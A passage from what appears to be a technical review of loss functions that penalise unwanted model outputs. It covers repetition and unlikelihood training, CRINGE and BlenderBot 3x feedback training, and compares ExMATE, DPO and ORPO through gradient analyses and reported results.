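Crowdworkers saw a prefix with two continuations and chose the more natural one. In two of the comparisons, the likelihood model used a better decoding method, nucleus sampling in one and beam blocking in the other. Nucleus (top-p) sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, here 0.9. Beam blocking is beam search that cannot repeat a 4-gram. All other continuations came from ordinary beam search.

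| Comparison | Wins–losses for the first | Win rate | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| token level v. likelihood | 17–13 | 57% | no |
| sequence level v. likelihood | 41–17 | 71% | yes |
| both levels v. likelihood | 41–9 | 82% | yes |
| both levels v. token level | 56–19 | 75% | yes |
| both levels v. sequence level | 38–27 | 59% | no |
| both levels v. likelihood with nucleus sampling | 47–33 | 59% | no |
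| both levels v. likelihood with beam blocking | 50–34 | 60% | no |

The last two rows matter most in practice, because people in 2019 could already use nucleus sampling or beam blocking instead of plain beam search. Welleck and colleagues claim that their method outperforms both alternatives. The significant evidence for this comes from a second group of judges, language researchers who did not know which model had produced which text. They preferred the unlikelihood model to nucleus sampling by 30 to 6 and to beam blocking by 25 to 9. The preference is clear, but it is based on only 70 judgements.

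The crowdworkers also preferred human text to the model with both penalties, by 46 to 26, but split 30–30 between human text and the model with only the sequence-level penalty. When the two models were compared directly, the one with both penalties won 59% of the time. These results don't fit well together, which suggests that the samples are too small to rank the two models.

### Rewarding text that doesn't repeat

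The sequence-level method needs a rule that identifies the bad tokens. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) replaced the rule with a score for the whole continuation, which could in principle measure any property, such as toxicity. It used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to increase a numerical reward, in this case 1 minus the share of repeated 4-grams.

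The model generates continuations for a batch of prefixes by greedy decoding. The update raises the log-probability of every token in continuations whose reward is above the batch average and lowers it in those whose reward is below, in proportion to the difference from that average. Gradient ascent therefore penalizes all the tokens in a continuation that repeats more than the others, including tokens that aren't repeats. Lagutin and colleagues alternated this update with sequence-level unlikelihood and maximum likelihood, and called the combination implicit unlikelihood training.

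Lagutin and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of GPT-2 on Wikitext-103, running each experiment five times. They report that likelihood alone gave 55% repeated 4-grams under greedy decoding. When half of the updates were for likelihood and half were against repetition, the rate was 5.6% with unlikelihood, 3.2% with the reward, and between 0.5% and 0.9% with both, depending on the weight of the reward. Perplexity was 18.6 for likelihood alone and between 19.2 and 19.5 in all the runs with a penalty or reward. Under nucleus sampling at 0.9, using both had no advantage over unlikelihood without the reward (0.6% to 0.7% repeated 4-grams, against 0.6%).

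Their attempts to reward each token separately worked less well than one reward for the whole continuation. Their printed samples also show that a model can improve its 4-gram score while its text remains poor. One continuation from a medium GPT-2 with unlikelihood training scored only 2.9% but contained the phrase "related related related jargon", which is a single 4-gram and doesn't count as repetition if it occurs only once.

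### Whether maximum likelihood is to blame

Welleck and colleagues found that changing the likelihood objective reduced repetition, and they conclude that the objective is a primary cause of it. This inference is weak because a remedy can work without removing the cause, and their method keeps a likelihood term throughout. With unlimited data and capacity, maximum likelihood training would recover the data distribution, and samples from it would repeat words as often as people do.

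The paper's sampling results suggest that decoding is a larger factor. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, the same likelihood model produced 1.5% repeated 4-grams instead of 44%. That is still above the 0.6% in human text, although discarding the least likely tokens may account for some of the difference.

They also argue that the model's next-token probabilities are wrong even before it generates any text, since 62% of its top predictions repeated one of the preceding 128 words, while only 49% of the actual next words did. But even a perfect model's top predictions can repeat earlier words more often than the actual text does. If at every position one particular earlier word had a 60% chance of coming next, and a new word came next otherwise, all of the model's top predictions would be repeats, but only 60% of the actual words would be.

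Comparing a model with its teacher gives better evidence that repetition comes from flaws in the trained model. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. On AIME problems under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, the larger model whose solutions it had trained on, looped in 4%. A student that perfectly learned its teacher's distribution would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

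They also show how likelihood training can turn such an error into a loop. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to an earlier step with probability 0.3. If the student can't tell the correct step from four others, maximizing likelihood splits the 0.7 equally among the five, giving each 0.14. Going back still has probability 0.3, so greedy decoding chooses it every time. The loop results from both the objective and the student's limitations. A penalty on going back would break the loop, but it would raise the probabilities of all five forward steps equally, so the student would still have to guess among them. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, has a similar limitation. In the experiments it removed most looping, but students still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

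Repetition in the training data may also contribute to repetitive output. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2023 that randomly hiding repeated words from a model's attention during training substantially reduced repetition. They argued that penalising repetition in the training data is the common factor behind several earlier remedies, including changes to the likelihood objective.

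### Loops in current models

Repetition is still a problem. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports severe repetition in most of the large reasoning models it tested, both open and closed. It also finds that models start repeating ideas before they repeat the same words, so a rule that looks for repeated n-grams detects a loop only after it has begun.

Sampling does not reliably get a model out of a repetition loop. Chen and Wang (2026) explain why in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*. The more often a passage has occurred, the more probable its next repetition becomes. Once the next token of the loop has a probability of at least 0.9, nucleus sampling at 0.9 discards every alternative and continues the loop. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and structured snippets up to 200 times in the context of eleven open models. Depending on the model and type of text, nucleus sampling left no alternative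 to continuing the loop during the last ten repetitions in 71% to 100% of these passages, whereas sampling from the full distribution always left one.

In ordinary generation, Qwen3-4B produced loops in 21% of generations when prompted for structured output and 0% when prompted for prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 16% and 7%.

Recent tests of unlikelihood give mixed results, and the source of the bad tokens may explain part of the difference. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the token-level penalty as a baseline on pruned models, which have had some parameters removed to save memory and time. Pruning makes looping more common, so the paper measured the share of outputs in which one repeated phrase took up more than 30% of the text. Adding the penalty to fine-tuning lowered this share from 7.3% to 5.4% for Llama-3.1-8B but raised it from 1.1% to 1.5% for Llama-2-13B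 and from 2.0% to 3.1% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The last two models rarely looped, and the increases amount to only about 4 and 11 outputs per thousand. Perplexity barely changed in any of the three.

Lee and colleagues object that unlikelihood lowers the probability of repeats without showing the model what to write instead. Their loss uses pairs of continuations that begin where a loop started, a bad one from the pruned model and a good one from the original. It lowered the three shares to 2.2%, 0.5% and 0.6%. When they changed only the first two tokens of each loop in an unpruned model's output and let the model continue, the share of repetitive outputs under greedy decoding fell from 26.6% to 10.8%.

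He, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, obtained a clearer benefit by taking bad examples from the model's own repetitive outputs. They started from on-policy self-distillation, in which a model generates solutions and is trained to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy that is also given the reference solution. Models trained this way sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

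To collect bad examples, He and colleagues searched the original model's outputs for passages that occurred at least three times. They took up to 256 tokens from the third occurrence as the bad example and kept everything before it as the context. Because the first two occurrences carry no penalty, a solution can restate something once, which the 2019 rule would penalise.

Adding the unlikelihood penalty reduced the share of Qwen3-1.7B's responses that reached the length limit from 7.55% to 2.92%. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose only from 23.0% to 23.7%, which could be due to chance. Stopping a loop apparently seldom leads the model to the right answer. Accuracy reached 27.8% when the model was also trained to match a frozen copy of itself on whether to stop or continue, but 4.77% of responses then reached the limit.

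Choosing the bad examples more carefully helped further. When He and colleagues collected loops from a model already trained with self-distillation, the share at the limit fell from 4.77% to 3.50% and accuracy rose to 28.4%. When another language model selected the examples, the share fell to 3.26% and accuracy stayed at 27.8%. The first method requires an extra training run, and the second requires an outside model.

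Decoding rules can reduce repetition without training, but they can also suppress useful repetition. DRY, a widely used rule, penalises tokens that would continue copying an earlier passage, and the penalty grows with the length of the copied passage. Chen and Wang found that DRY lowered accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. They propose a penalty that grows instead with the number of times a continuation has already occurred. This penalty preserved accuracy and left only 1 of 1,800 structured generations running to the length limit, although lists then contained fewer new items. The baselines used by He and colleagues did not include a decoding penalty, so their results do not show whether unlikelihood training would improve on one this effective.

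## Penalising labelled bad replies in dialogue

A program can find repeated phrases by counting, but no simple rule finds insults or contradictions. Developers therefore ask people to label whole replies as bad, or train classifiers on people's judgements to label them. With these labels, developers can penalise almost any fault, but the labels are less precise than a repetition rule, which marks particular tokens. A label covers every token in the reply, and most of those are harmless.

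If a speaker has said "I do not like running", then saying "I love running." would be a contradiction, while "I despise running." would be consistent. These two sentences differ only in the verb, so a penalty on the whole bad sentence also penalises "I", "running" and the full stop, which can make those tokens less likely in ordinary conversation.

### Harmless words under gradient ascent

He and Glass (2019) ran into this problem in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, which used an earlier method based on the gradient ascent penalty. They wrote a list of 500 malicious replies, such as "you are stupid", and searched for inputs that made a small recurrent network likely to produce them. When they found such an input, they penalised the reply after that input. They alternated these updates with maximum likelihood updates on ordinary training text.

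Frequent words in the list became improbable even in normal text, especially when the likelihood term had little weight. He and Glass therefore stopped penalising "you", "i", "me", "are", "to", "do" and the token that ends a reply. In "i hate you", only "hate" still carried a penalty. With this exemption, the share of listed replies that the search could trigger fell from 16.4% to 0% for a model trained on technical-support chats. For similar replies outside the training list it fell from 12.6% to 2%, and perplexity rose only from 59.5 to 60.4. On film subtitles, perplexity rose more, from 70.8 to 77.9.

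They also penalised replies that the model overused, such as "I don't know". Because the end token occurs in every bad reply, the penalty lowered its probability so much that the model wrote long, ungrammatical sentences. Removing the penalty on that token made replies extremely short, so He and Glass reduced it to a tenth of its strength instead. A list of exempt words needs tuning by hand, and it can't handle a word that is harmless in one bad reply and offensive in another.

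### Unlikelihood from copied phrases to contradictions

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the unlikelihood loss to four faults in dialogue. For three of them, a program could still choose the bad tokens in the model's replies. It marked n-grams copied from the context, n-grams repeated within the reply, and words that the model used more often than people do. The weight on an overused word was p_model log(p_model / p_human), where p_model is the word's frequency in the model's recent output and p_human is its frequency in human text.

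The penalties reduced the faults they targeted but sometimes made another fault worse. In long answers to questions, the share of repeated n-grams fell from 61.7% to 5.5%, compared with 1.0% in human answers, while perplexity rose from 21.0 to 21.4. In conversations based on a supplied Wikipedia passage, a penalty on copying cut the share of copied n-grams from 44.1% to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%. A penalty strength of 1,000 on overused words brought the most common words down to their human frequency but raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4. Evaluators didn't significantly prefer that model to the likelihood model, although they did prefer models trained at strengths of 10 and 100.

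Some copying is legitimate because a reply needs facts from the passage, so *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) penalises only the passage token that has the highest probability under the model at each position.

For contradictions, Li and colleagues needed labels. They took them from Dialogue NLI, a collection of sentence pairs from conversations. Crowdworkers had summarised sentences as triples, which for the earlier example might be "I, dislike, running", and the dataset's creators inferred from the triples whether one sentence entailed the other, contradicted it or was neutral. Li and colleagues used about 310,000 entailing and neutral pairs as good examples and 110,000 contradicting pairs as bad ones, with a penalty on every token of the contradicting sentence. They then measured the perplexity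 of the second sentence in held-out pairs, and how often the model gave an acceptable sentence a lower perplexity than a contradicting one:

| Second sentence | Perplexity, likelihood | Perplexity, unlikelihood | Ranked above a contradiction, likelihood | Ranked above a contradiction, unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailed, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| entailed, matched only by triple | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
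| neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| contradicting | 12.5 | 248.9 | – | – |

The likelihood model assigned lower perplexity to contradictions than to neutral sentences, probably because a contradiction reuses many of the words in the sentence before it. Unlikelihood training reversed this and raised perplexity on ordinary conversation only slightly, from 11.4 to 11.9. The effect was weaker when the input was a whole conversation instead of one sentence. The perplexity of contradictions then rose only from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model still ranked a contradiction above a neutral reply 30% of the time.

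The harmless words seem to have survived because they also occurred in good examples. The perplexity of "I love running." rose from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker dislikes running, but fell from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker likes it. A general drop in the probability of these words could not explain both changes, so the model had learned to use the context. However, entailed sentences matched only by triple became harder to predict, even though the good examples included sentences of that kind.

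The experiment doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution. The likelihood model was trained on general conversation without the good sentence pairs, so some of the improvement may come from those pairs. Li and colleagues also measured only the probabilities of given sentences, and a model that ranks sentences better may still contradict itself when it generates its own.

### A likely alternative for each bad token

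Unlikelihood training pushes up every token except the bad one. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, proposed a penalty that pushes up a single alternative instead. CRINGE stands for "contrastive iterative negative generation". Good replies still get the maximum-likelihood loss. For each token b in a bad reply, training does the following:

1. The model computes the logits for that position, given the conversation and the bad reply so far.
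2. A program takes the k tokens with the highest logits, leaving out b. Adolphs and colleagues set k to 5.
3. It draws one of these tokens, a, at random in proportion to the model's probabilities.
4. The loss treats a and b as the only two choices and a as the correct one.

The last step is a softmax over two logits:

−log [exp(z_a) / (exp(z_a) + exp(z_b))] = log(1 + exp(z_b − z_a)).

Let r = p_b / (p_a + p_b), which is the bad token's share of the probability that the two tokens hold together. The derivative of the loss is r with respect to z_b and −r with respect to z_a, so the pushes are:

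- on the bad token b: −r
- on the drawn token a: +r
- on every other token: 0

In the example of the Australian capital, "Sydney" is the bad token and has probability 0.60. Only three other tokens exist, so all are candidates. The program draws "Canberra" 50% of the time, "home" 37.5% and "called" 12.5%.

| Token | Unlikelihood | CRINGE, "Canberra" drawn | CRINGE, "home" drawn | CRINGE, "called" drawn | CRINGE, average |
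|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good ("Canberra") | +0.300 | +0.750 | 0 | 0 | +0.375 |
| bad ("Sydney") | −0.600 | −0.750 | −0.800 | −0.923 | −0.790 |
| other ("home") | +0.225 | 0 | +0.800 | 0 | +0.300 |
| other ("called") | +0.075 | 0 | 0 | +0.923 | +0.115 |

A single CRINGE update is very different from an unlikelihood update, but the average over many draws is fairly similar. When every other token is a candidate, the average push on token k equals the unlikelihood push divided by p_b + p_k. It is therefore always larger, by the largest factor when the bad token and token k are both unlikely.

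The losses differ more when the bad token is rare. With "Sydney" at 0.01 and the other tokens in their earlier proportions, unlikelihood pushes "Canberra", "home" and "called" up by 0.0050, 0.0037 and 0.0012, while CRINGE pushes them up by an average of 0.0099, 0.0098 and 0.0093. CRINGE draws a likely candidate more often but gives it a smaller push each time, and the two effects almost cancel. Nearly equal pushes keep the candidates' probabilities in about the same ratio, so on average CRINGE favours whichever alternative was already most likely less than unlikelihood does.

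The loss does not distinguish right alternatives from wrong ones. If "Melbourne" were among the top five candidates, some draws would raise its probability too. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a model good enough to supply reasonable candidates.

Like unlikelihood, CRINGE also penalises harmless words. If the bad example is "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and the model gives the full stop a probability of 0.99, then r is at least 0.99 whichever alternative the program draws. CRINGE therefore pushes the full stop down at least as strongly as unlikelihood does, and pushes some unsuitable token up by the same amount. Good examples again have to counter the penalty on harmless words. At a penalty strength of 1, a token equally common in good and bad replies settles at a probability of about 0.31 under CRINGE with five equally likely alternatives, compared with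 0.5 under unlikelihood.

### Generating, labelling and retraining

The method is called "iterative" because it repeats training with the loss. Adolphs and colleagues first train the model on the labelled replies and train a classifier on the same labels. The model then generates new replies to the contexts in the training set, the classifier labels them good or bad, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. The new bad examples show faults that remained after the previous round. The experiments used at most two rounds.

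Adolphs and colleagues tested three tasks. For safety, a 400-million-parameter model replied to toxic comments, and a classifier checked whether its replies were safe. For contradiction, a model of the same size continued conversations from a dataset of human-labelled contradictions, and a classifier again evaluated the replies. For open-domain dialogue, they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model that used a search engine on about 22,000 conversations in which people had rated its replies. They scored this model by F1, which measures word overlap with a human reply.

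The baselines included a reranker, which generates several replies and picks the one a classifier rates best, and Director, a model with a second output that scores each token as wanted or unwanted. The test results were as follows, except that the F1 figures also include validation data:

| Method | Safe replies | Replies without contradiction | Open-domain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
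| reranker | 74.6% | 87.0% | 16.0 |
| unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| Director | 95.2% | 94.7% | 16.8 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, two rounds | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

Unlikelihood was trained for only one round, though the method allows more, so the fairest comparison is with CRINGE after one round. CRINGE was ahead by 7.8 percentage points on safety and slightly ahead on the other two tasks. It was about level with Director on safety. As safety improved, F1 in ordinary conversation also rose, from 15.9 to 16.5 after one round.

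The 99.9% calls for some caution because the same classifier scored the replies and labelled the examples for the second round. But a separate toxicity detector also gave 99.9% for two rounds, compared with 97.5% for one round and 93.8% for unlikelihood. The second round was less successful in open-domain dialogue. On topics absent from the training data, F1 was 18.5 for unlikelihood, 18.4 for one round of CRINGE and 17.8 for two, while perplexity was 9.0, 9.6 and 11.6 respectively. Adolphs and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause.

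CRINGE's lead may not come from its choice of an alternative. The loss also lowers the probability of rare bad tokens more strongly than unlikelihood does. Adolphs and colleagues tuned the penalty strength for both losses, but tuning can't remove a difference that varies with the token's probability. Comparing CRINGE with a version that draws its alternatives at random would have helped to settle this.

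### Feedback from the public

These models were small by current standards. A later test started from BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot that Meta opened to the US public in August 2022. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on its conversations.

Users could mark replies with a thumb up or down, but their labels were unreliable. Crowdworkers rated as good 53% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical and 46% of those marked as inappropriate. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on crowdworkers' labels, users' labels and existing safety data, and used it to label all the chatbot's replies.

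The researchers compared training methods on a version with 3 billion parameters, using the classifier to score new replies. It rated 83.3% of the original model's replies good. Maximum likelihood on only the replies labelled good raised this to 90.3%, and adding the bad replies with CRINGE raised it to 90.4%. Most of the first round's gain in rated quality therefore came from filtering the good examples. The bad examples made more difference to F1 against replies written by the researchers' colleagues, raising it from 16.6 to 17.5. A second round, which added both good and bad replies, reached 94.5% according to the results table, although the paper's text gives 90.4%. The second round had no run on good replies alone for comparison.

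At full size, evaluators rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies good, against 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. That difference reflects all the changes Xu and colleagues made, so it can't be attributed to CRINGE alone.

Their safety experiments, on the smaller model, gave a less favourable result for penalties on labelled replies. They started from the model trained for one round with CRINGE and tried several kinds of extra data:

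| Extra training data | Replies rated good | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations |
|---|---|---|
| none | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| unsafe replies as bad examples | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| one fixed safe reply as a good example | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| varied safe replies as good examples | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| varied safe replies, good in unsafe contexts and bad in safe ones | 90.4% | 99.6% |

Penalising unsafe replies made conversation much worse and barely improved safety. Training the model on replacement replies worked much better. One option was a fixed reply that called the subject sensitive and asked to talk about something else, but a model can learn to give such a reply everywhere. Using varied replies that mentioned the topic at hand reduced this problem.

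Also using CRINGE to penalise these polite refusals in safe conversations gave the best balance. The refusals contain no offensive words and are bad only because of where they occur, so a label on the whole reply is accurate. The same refusals also appear as good examples after unsafe messages, so the model still learns to use them where they are appropriate.

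## Comparing a good answer with a bad one in a single loss

Unlikelihood training and CRINGE can penalise a bad answer without comparing it with a good one. But many datasets pair a good answer with a bad answer to the same prompt. HH-RLHF, for example, contains about 170,000 conversations with an assistant, each ending in two machine-written replies and a person's choice between them. Training on the good answers alone may not separate them from the bad ones. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters on only the good answers in HH-RLHF, and the log-probabilities of the bad answers rose along with those of the good ones.

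Hong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a direct penalty on tokens outside the good answer. Maximum likelihood lowers the probability of those tokens only in contexts taken from the good answer, and a bad answer no longer matches those contexts after its first different word. From then on, what the model has learned about writing assistant-like replies can raise the probability of the bad answer as much as that of the good one.

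ExMATE, DPO and ORPO each put both answers into one loss. Their gradients all raise the good answer's log-probability and lower the bad answer's. The losses differ in how much weight they give each answer.

### ExMATE

*CausalDialogue* (Tuan, Albalak and colleagues, 2022) introduced ExMATE, short for "exponential maximum average treatment effect". In causal inference, a treatment effect is the difference between an outcome with a treatment and the outcome without it. In ExMATE, the treatment is the preceding utterance and the outcome is the probability of the reply, so the effect is the reply's probability after the right utterance minus its probability after a wrong one.

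To stabilise training, Tuan and colleagues replaced the first probability with its logarithm. They left the second as a plain probability because the logarithm is so steep near zero that its gradient would have dominated the loss. They thus chose the linear penalty over the gradient ascent penalty.

The loss as printed in 2022 uses the probability of the whole reply, which is tiny for any text of ordinary length. If each of 20 tokens has probability 0.3, the reply has probability 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and a penalty of that size does nothing. Tuan and Wang use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead. Let P_good and P_bad be the probabilities of the two whole answers, and T_good and T_bad their lengths in tokens. The loss is

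−(1/T_good) log P_good + α G, where G = P_bad^(1/T_bad).

The derivative of an exponential is the exponential itself, so the gradient of G is G times the gradient of (1/T_bad) log P_bad. One step of gradient descent therefore moves the parameters in the direction

∇[(1/T_good) log P_good] − α G ∇[(1/T_bad) log P_bad].

The good answer keeps the weight of 1 it has under maximum likelihood, no matter how unlikely the bad answer becomes. The bad answer's weight is αG.

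G is also the reciprocal of the bad answer's perplexity, so the penalty is usually weak. At α = 1, a bad answer with a perplexity of 10 gets a weight of 0.1. In the 2022 experiments, a model trained by maximum likelihood had a perplexity of about 17 on wrongly paired replies, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.06. With weights this small, ExMATE should behave much like maximum likelihood.

### DPO

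Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived DPO from reinforcement learning with human feedback. In that method, developers first train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to maximize the reward minus β times the language model's KL divergence from the reference model. The positive constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

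For a given reward r, this problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and divides by a constant Z, which depends only on the prompt, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r = β log(P / P_ref) + β log Z,

where P is the answer's probability under the best model and P_ref its probability under the reference model.

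Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ(r_1 − r_2). The sigmoid function σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a probability. Both answers follow the same prompt, so Z cancels, and maximum likelihood on people's choices becomes a loss on the language model itself:

−log σ(m), where m = β [log(P_good / P_ref,good) − log(P_bad / P_ref,bad)].

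The expression in brackets is the margin over the reference model, or how much further apart the two log-probabilities are than they were before training. The step direction is

β σ(−m) [∇ log P_good − ∇ log P_bad].

Both answers get the same weight, βσ(−m), where m is β times the margin. Training usually starts from the reference model, where m is 0 and σ(−m) is 0.5. With β = 0.1, a common setting, σ(−m) falls to 0.27 at a margin of 10, to 0.047 at 30 and to 0.007 at 50. For answers of 100 tokens, a margin of 30 averages 0.3 per token.

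A higher β makes the weight larger at first but makes it fall sooner. At a margin of 5, σ(−m) is 0.38 with β = 0.1 and 0.007 with β = 1.

Because the weight depends only on the margin, DPO can stop learning from a pair before the good answer has become likely. If the good answer's log-probability fell by 10 and the bad answer's fell by 60, the margin would be 50 and the loss would be close to zero.

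### The "unlikelihood" baseline in the DPO paper

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with a baseline that they called unlikelihood. The main text describes it as maximising the good answer's probability and minimising the bad answer's, which could mean several penalties. The appendix specifies the log-probability, so the loss was

−log P_good + α log P_bad,

with α between 0 and 1. Despite the name, this is the gradient ascent penalty. It contains no log(1 − p) term. At α = 1, its gradient has the same direction as DPO's, but the weight on each pair never shrinks.

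The baseline worked well enough for the authors to keep it in their simplest experiment, which trained a model to write positive film reviews. On summaries of forum posts it collapsed, and the printed samples are almost entirely the word "when". The authors blamed unconstrained minimisation of likelihood and left the baseline out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons. Their explanation seems right, because the penalty has no minimum.

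The failure is good evidence that DPO needs its shrinking weight. We can conclude little from it about the unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues, which pushes down a bad token less strongly as the token becomes less likely. Tuan and Wang later used that loss to train Pythia-2.8B, the model that Rafailov and colleagues had used for dialogue, on HH-RLHF. The model's perplexity and its separation of good from bad answers followed trends similar to those under maximum likelihood.

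### ORPO's odds

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, adds a comparison of the two answers to the maximum-likelihood loss. Hong and colleagues define P as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and its odds as P/(1 − P). The loss is

−log P_good + α [−log σ(log odds_good − log odds_bad)].

The bad answer's log-odds are the sum of a gradient ascent penalty, log P_bad, and an unlikelihood penalty, −log(1 − P_bad), so lowering them lowers both penalties. Hong and colleagues cite unlikelihood training as part of their motivation, but the unlikelihood penalty usually has the smaller gradient. Its gradient is P_bad/(1 − P_bad) times that of log P_bad, or 0.11 times for a bad answer with a perplexity of 10.

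Adding the two parts gives a factor of 1/(1 − P_bad). A factor of this form is largest when an answer's probability is high, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when the probability is low.

The table shows the weight each loss gives to the gradient of an answer's log-probability. The log-probability is averaged per token for ExMATE and ORPO and summed over tokens for DPO. In ORPO's row, δ is odds_bad / (odds_good + odds_bad), which is 0.5 when the two answers are equally likely and shrinks as the good answer becomes more likely relative to the bad one.

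| Loss | Weight on the good answer | Weight on the bad answer | Needs a reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExMATE | 1 | αG | no |
| DPO | βσ(−m) | βσ(−m) | yes |
| ORPO | 1 + αδ/(1 − P_good) | αδ/(1 − P_bad) | no |

ORPO thus combines a permanent likelihood term, as in ExMATE, with a contrast that fades, as in DPO. *RainbowPO* (2024), which restates both ORPO and DPO, also identifies their differences as ORPO's likelihood term and its lack of a reference model.

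In one comparison, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, in three ways on the same data. With GPT-4 as the judge, its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 48% of the time after maximum likelihood training, 51% after maximum likelihood training followed by DPO, and 72% after ORPO. The DPO baseline may have been weak, because a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 trained with the same procedure produced output that Hong and colleagues could not evaluate.

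### Two answers that differ in one word

Whole-answer weights do not show what happens to individual tokens, so Tuan and Wang split the positions in a pair of answers into those where the tokens differ and those where they match. In one of their examples, the good answer is "I'm doing great today" and the bad answer is "I'm doing great yesterday".

Suppose both answer the prompt "How are you?" and that "I'm" is a single token. The table uses invented probabilities for the shared words and for three possible fourth tokens. The good answer has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.032 and the bad one has probability 0.0016, so G = 0.0016^(1/4) = 0.2. The penalty strength is 1. For the pushes, the table omits the factor of 1/4 that comes from averaging over four tokens, and it gives the DPO pushes as multiples of DPO's shared weight.

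| Token | Probability | Likelihood alone | With unlikelihood | ExMATE | ExMATE as Tuan and Wang analyse it | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared ("I'm") | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.60 | +0.16 | +0.04 | 0 |
| shared ("doing") | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.40 | +0.25 | 0 |
| shared ("great") | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.48 | +0.36 | 0 |
| good ("today") | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.802 | +0.84 | +0.802 | +1 |
| bad ("yesterday") | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.208 | −0.020 | −1 |
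| other (full stop) | 0.60 | −0.60 | −0.594 | −0.48 | −0.594 | 0 |

Where the answers differ, every loss pushes "today" up and "yesterday" down. Maximum likelihood, unlikelihood and ExMATE also push down the full stop, which would have ended an equally good answer. In DPO, the likelihood and penalty pushes on the full stop cancel.

Tuan and Wang's conclusion that DPO only exchanges probability between the good and the bad token holds for the logits but not for the probabilities. Raising the logit of "today" by 0.1 and lowering that of "yesterday" by 0.1 changes the probability of "today" from 0.200 to 0.217, "yesterday" from 0.010 to 0.009 and the full stop from 0.600 to 0.588. About 93% of the increase for "today" comes from tokens in neither answer, because "yesterday" had a probability of only 0.010 to begin with.

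At the shared words, unlikelihood pulls each probability towards 0.5, as explained earlier, so it lowers the probability of "I'm". ExMATE still raises the probability of all three words. DPO has no effect on them, because the two answers have identical gradients up to the first word that differs, and these cancel.

Tuan and Wang reach a different result for DPO, concluding that it lowers the probability of shared tokens whenever the good answer is already more probable than the bad one. In this example the good answer is 20 times as probable, but the push on every shared token is exactly zero. The error seems to come from their notation, which uses the same symbol for the probability of a token and the probability of a whole answer.

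### What the analysis assumes

Tuan and Wang assume that next-token probabilities are nearly equal in the two texts. In the example, this holds exactly through the fourth word, because both answers have the same context for each of those words. After that, the contexts differ.

They state that the difference is always zero on HH-RLHF because both answers follow the same prompt. But the model also conditions on the answer so far, as in their own definition, and two separately written replies usually diverge within a few words. The analysis is therefore only approximate for most of a typical HH-RLHF reply.

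When the contexts differ, DPO's push on a shared token is the token's probability in the bad text minus its probability in the good text, multiplied by DPO's weight. If a full stop followed each answer, with probability 0.9 after "today" in the good answer and 0.7 after "yesterday" in the bad one, the push would be −0.2 times the weight. DPO would make the full stop less likely because it is already more likely in the good answer than in the bad one. This is one of several ways DPO can lower the probability of good text.

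Tuan and Wang also simplify ExMATE. The real loss gives every token in the bad answer the same weight, G, but they replace G with the token's own probability, which turns ExMATE into a linear penalty on each token. Their derivation in the appendix relies partly on an algebraic error, treating exp((1/T) log P) as exp(1/T) times P.

This makes ExMATE look worse than it is. In the example, the real penalties are −0.198 on "yesterday" and −0.04 on "I'm", compared with −0.0099 and −0.16 in their version. The real loss penalizes the least likely tokens in a bad answer most heavily. Here that token is the error, but an unusual, harmless word would be penalized in the same way.

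At higher strengths, the two versions can even differ in direction. At α = 5, the largest value in Tuan and Wang's experiments, their formula pushes "I'm" down by 0.6, while the real loss does not move it because αG is exactly 1 and the two terms cancel on all the shared words.

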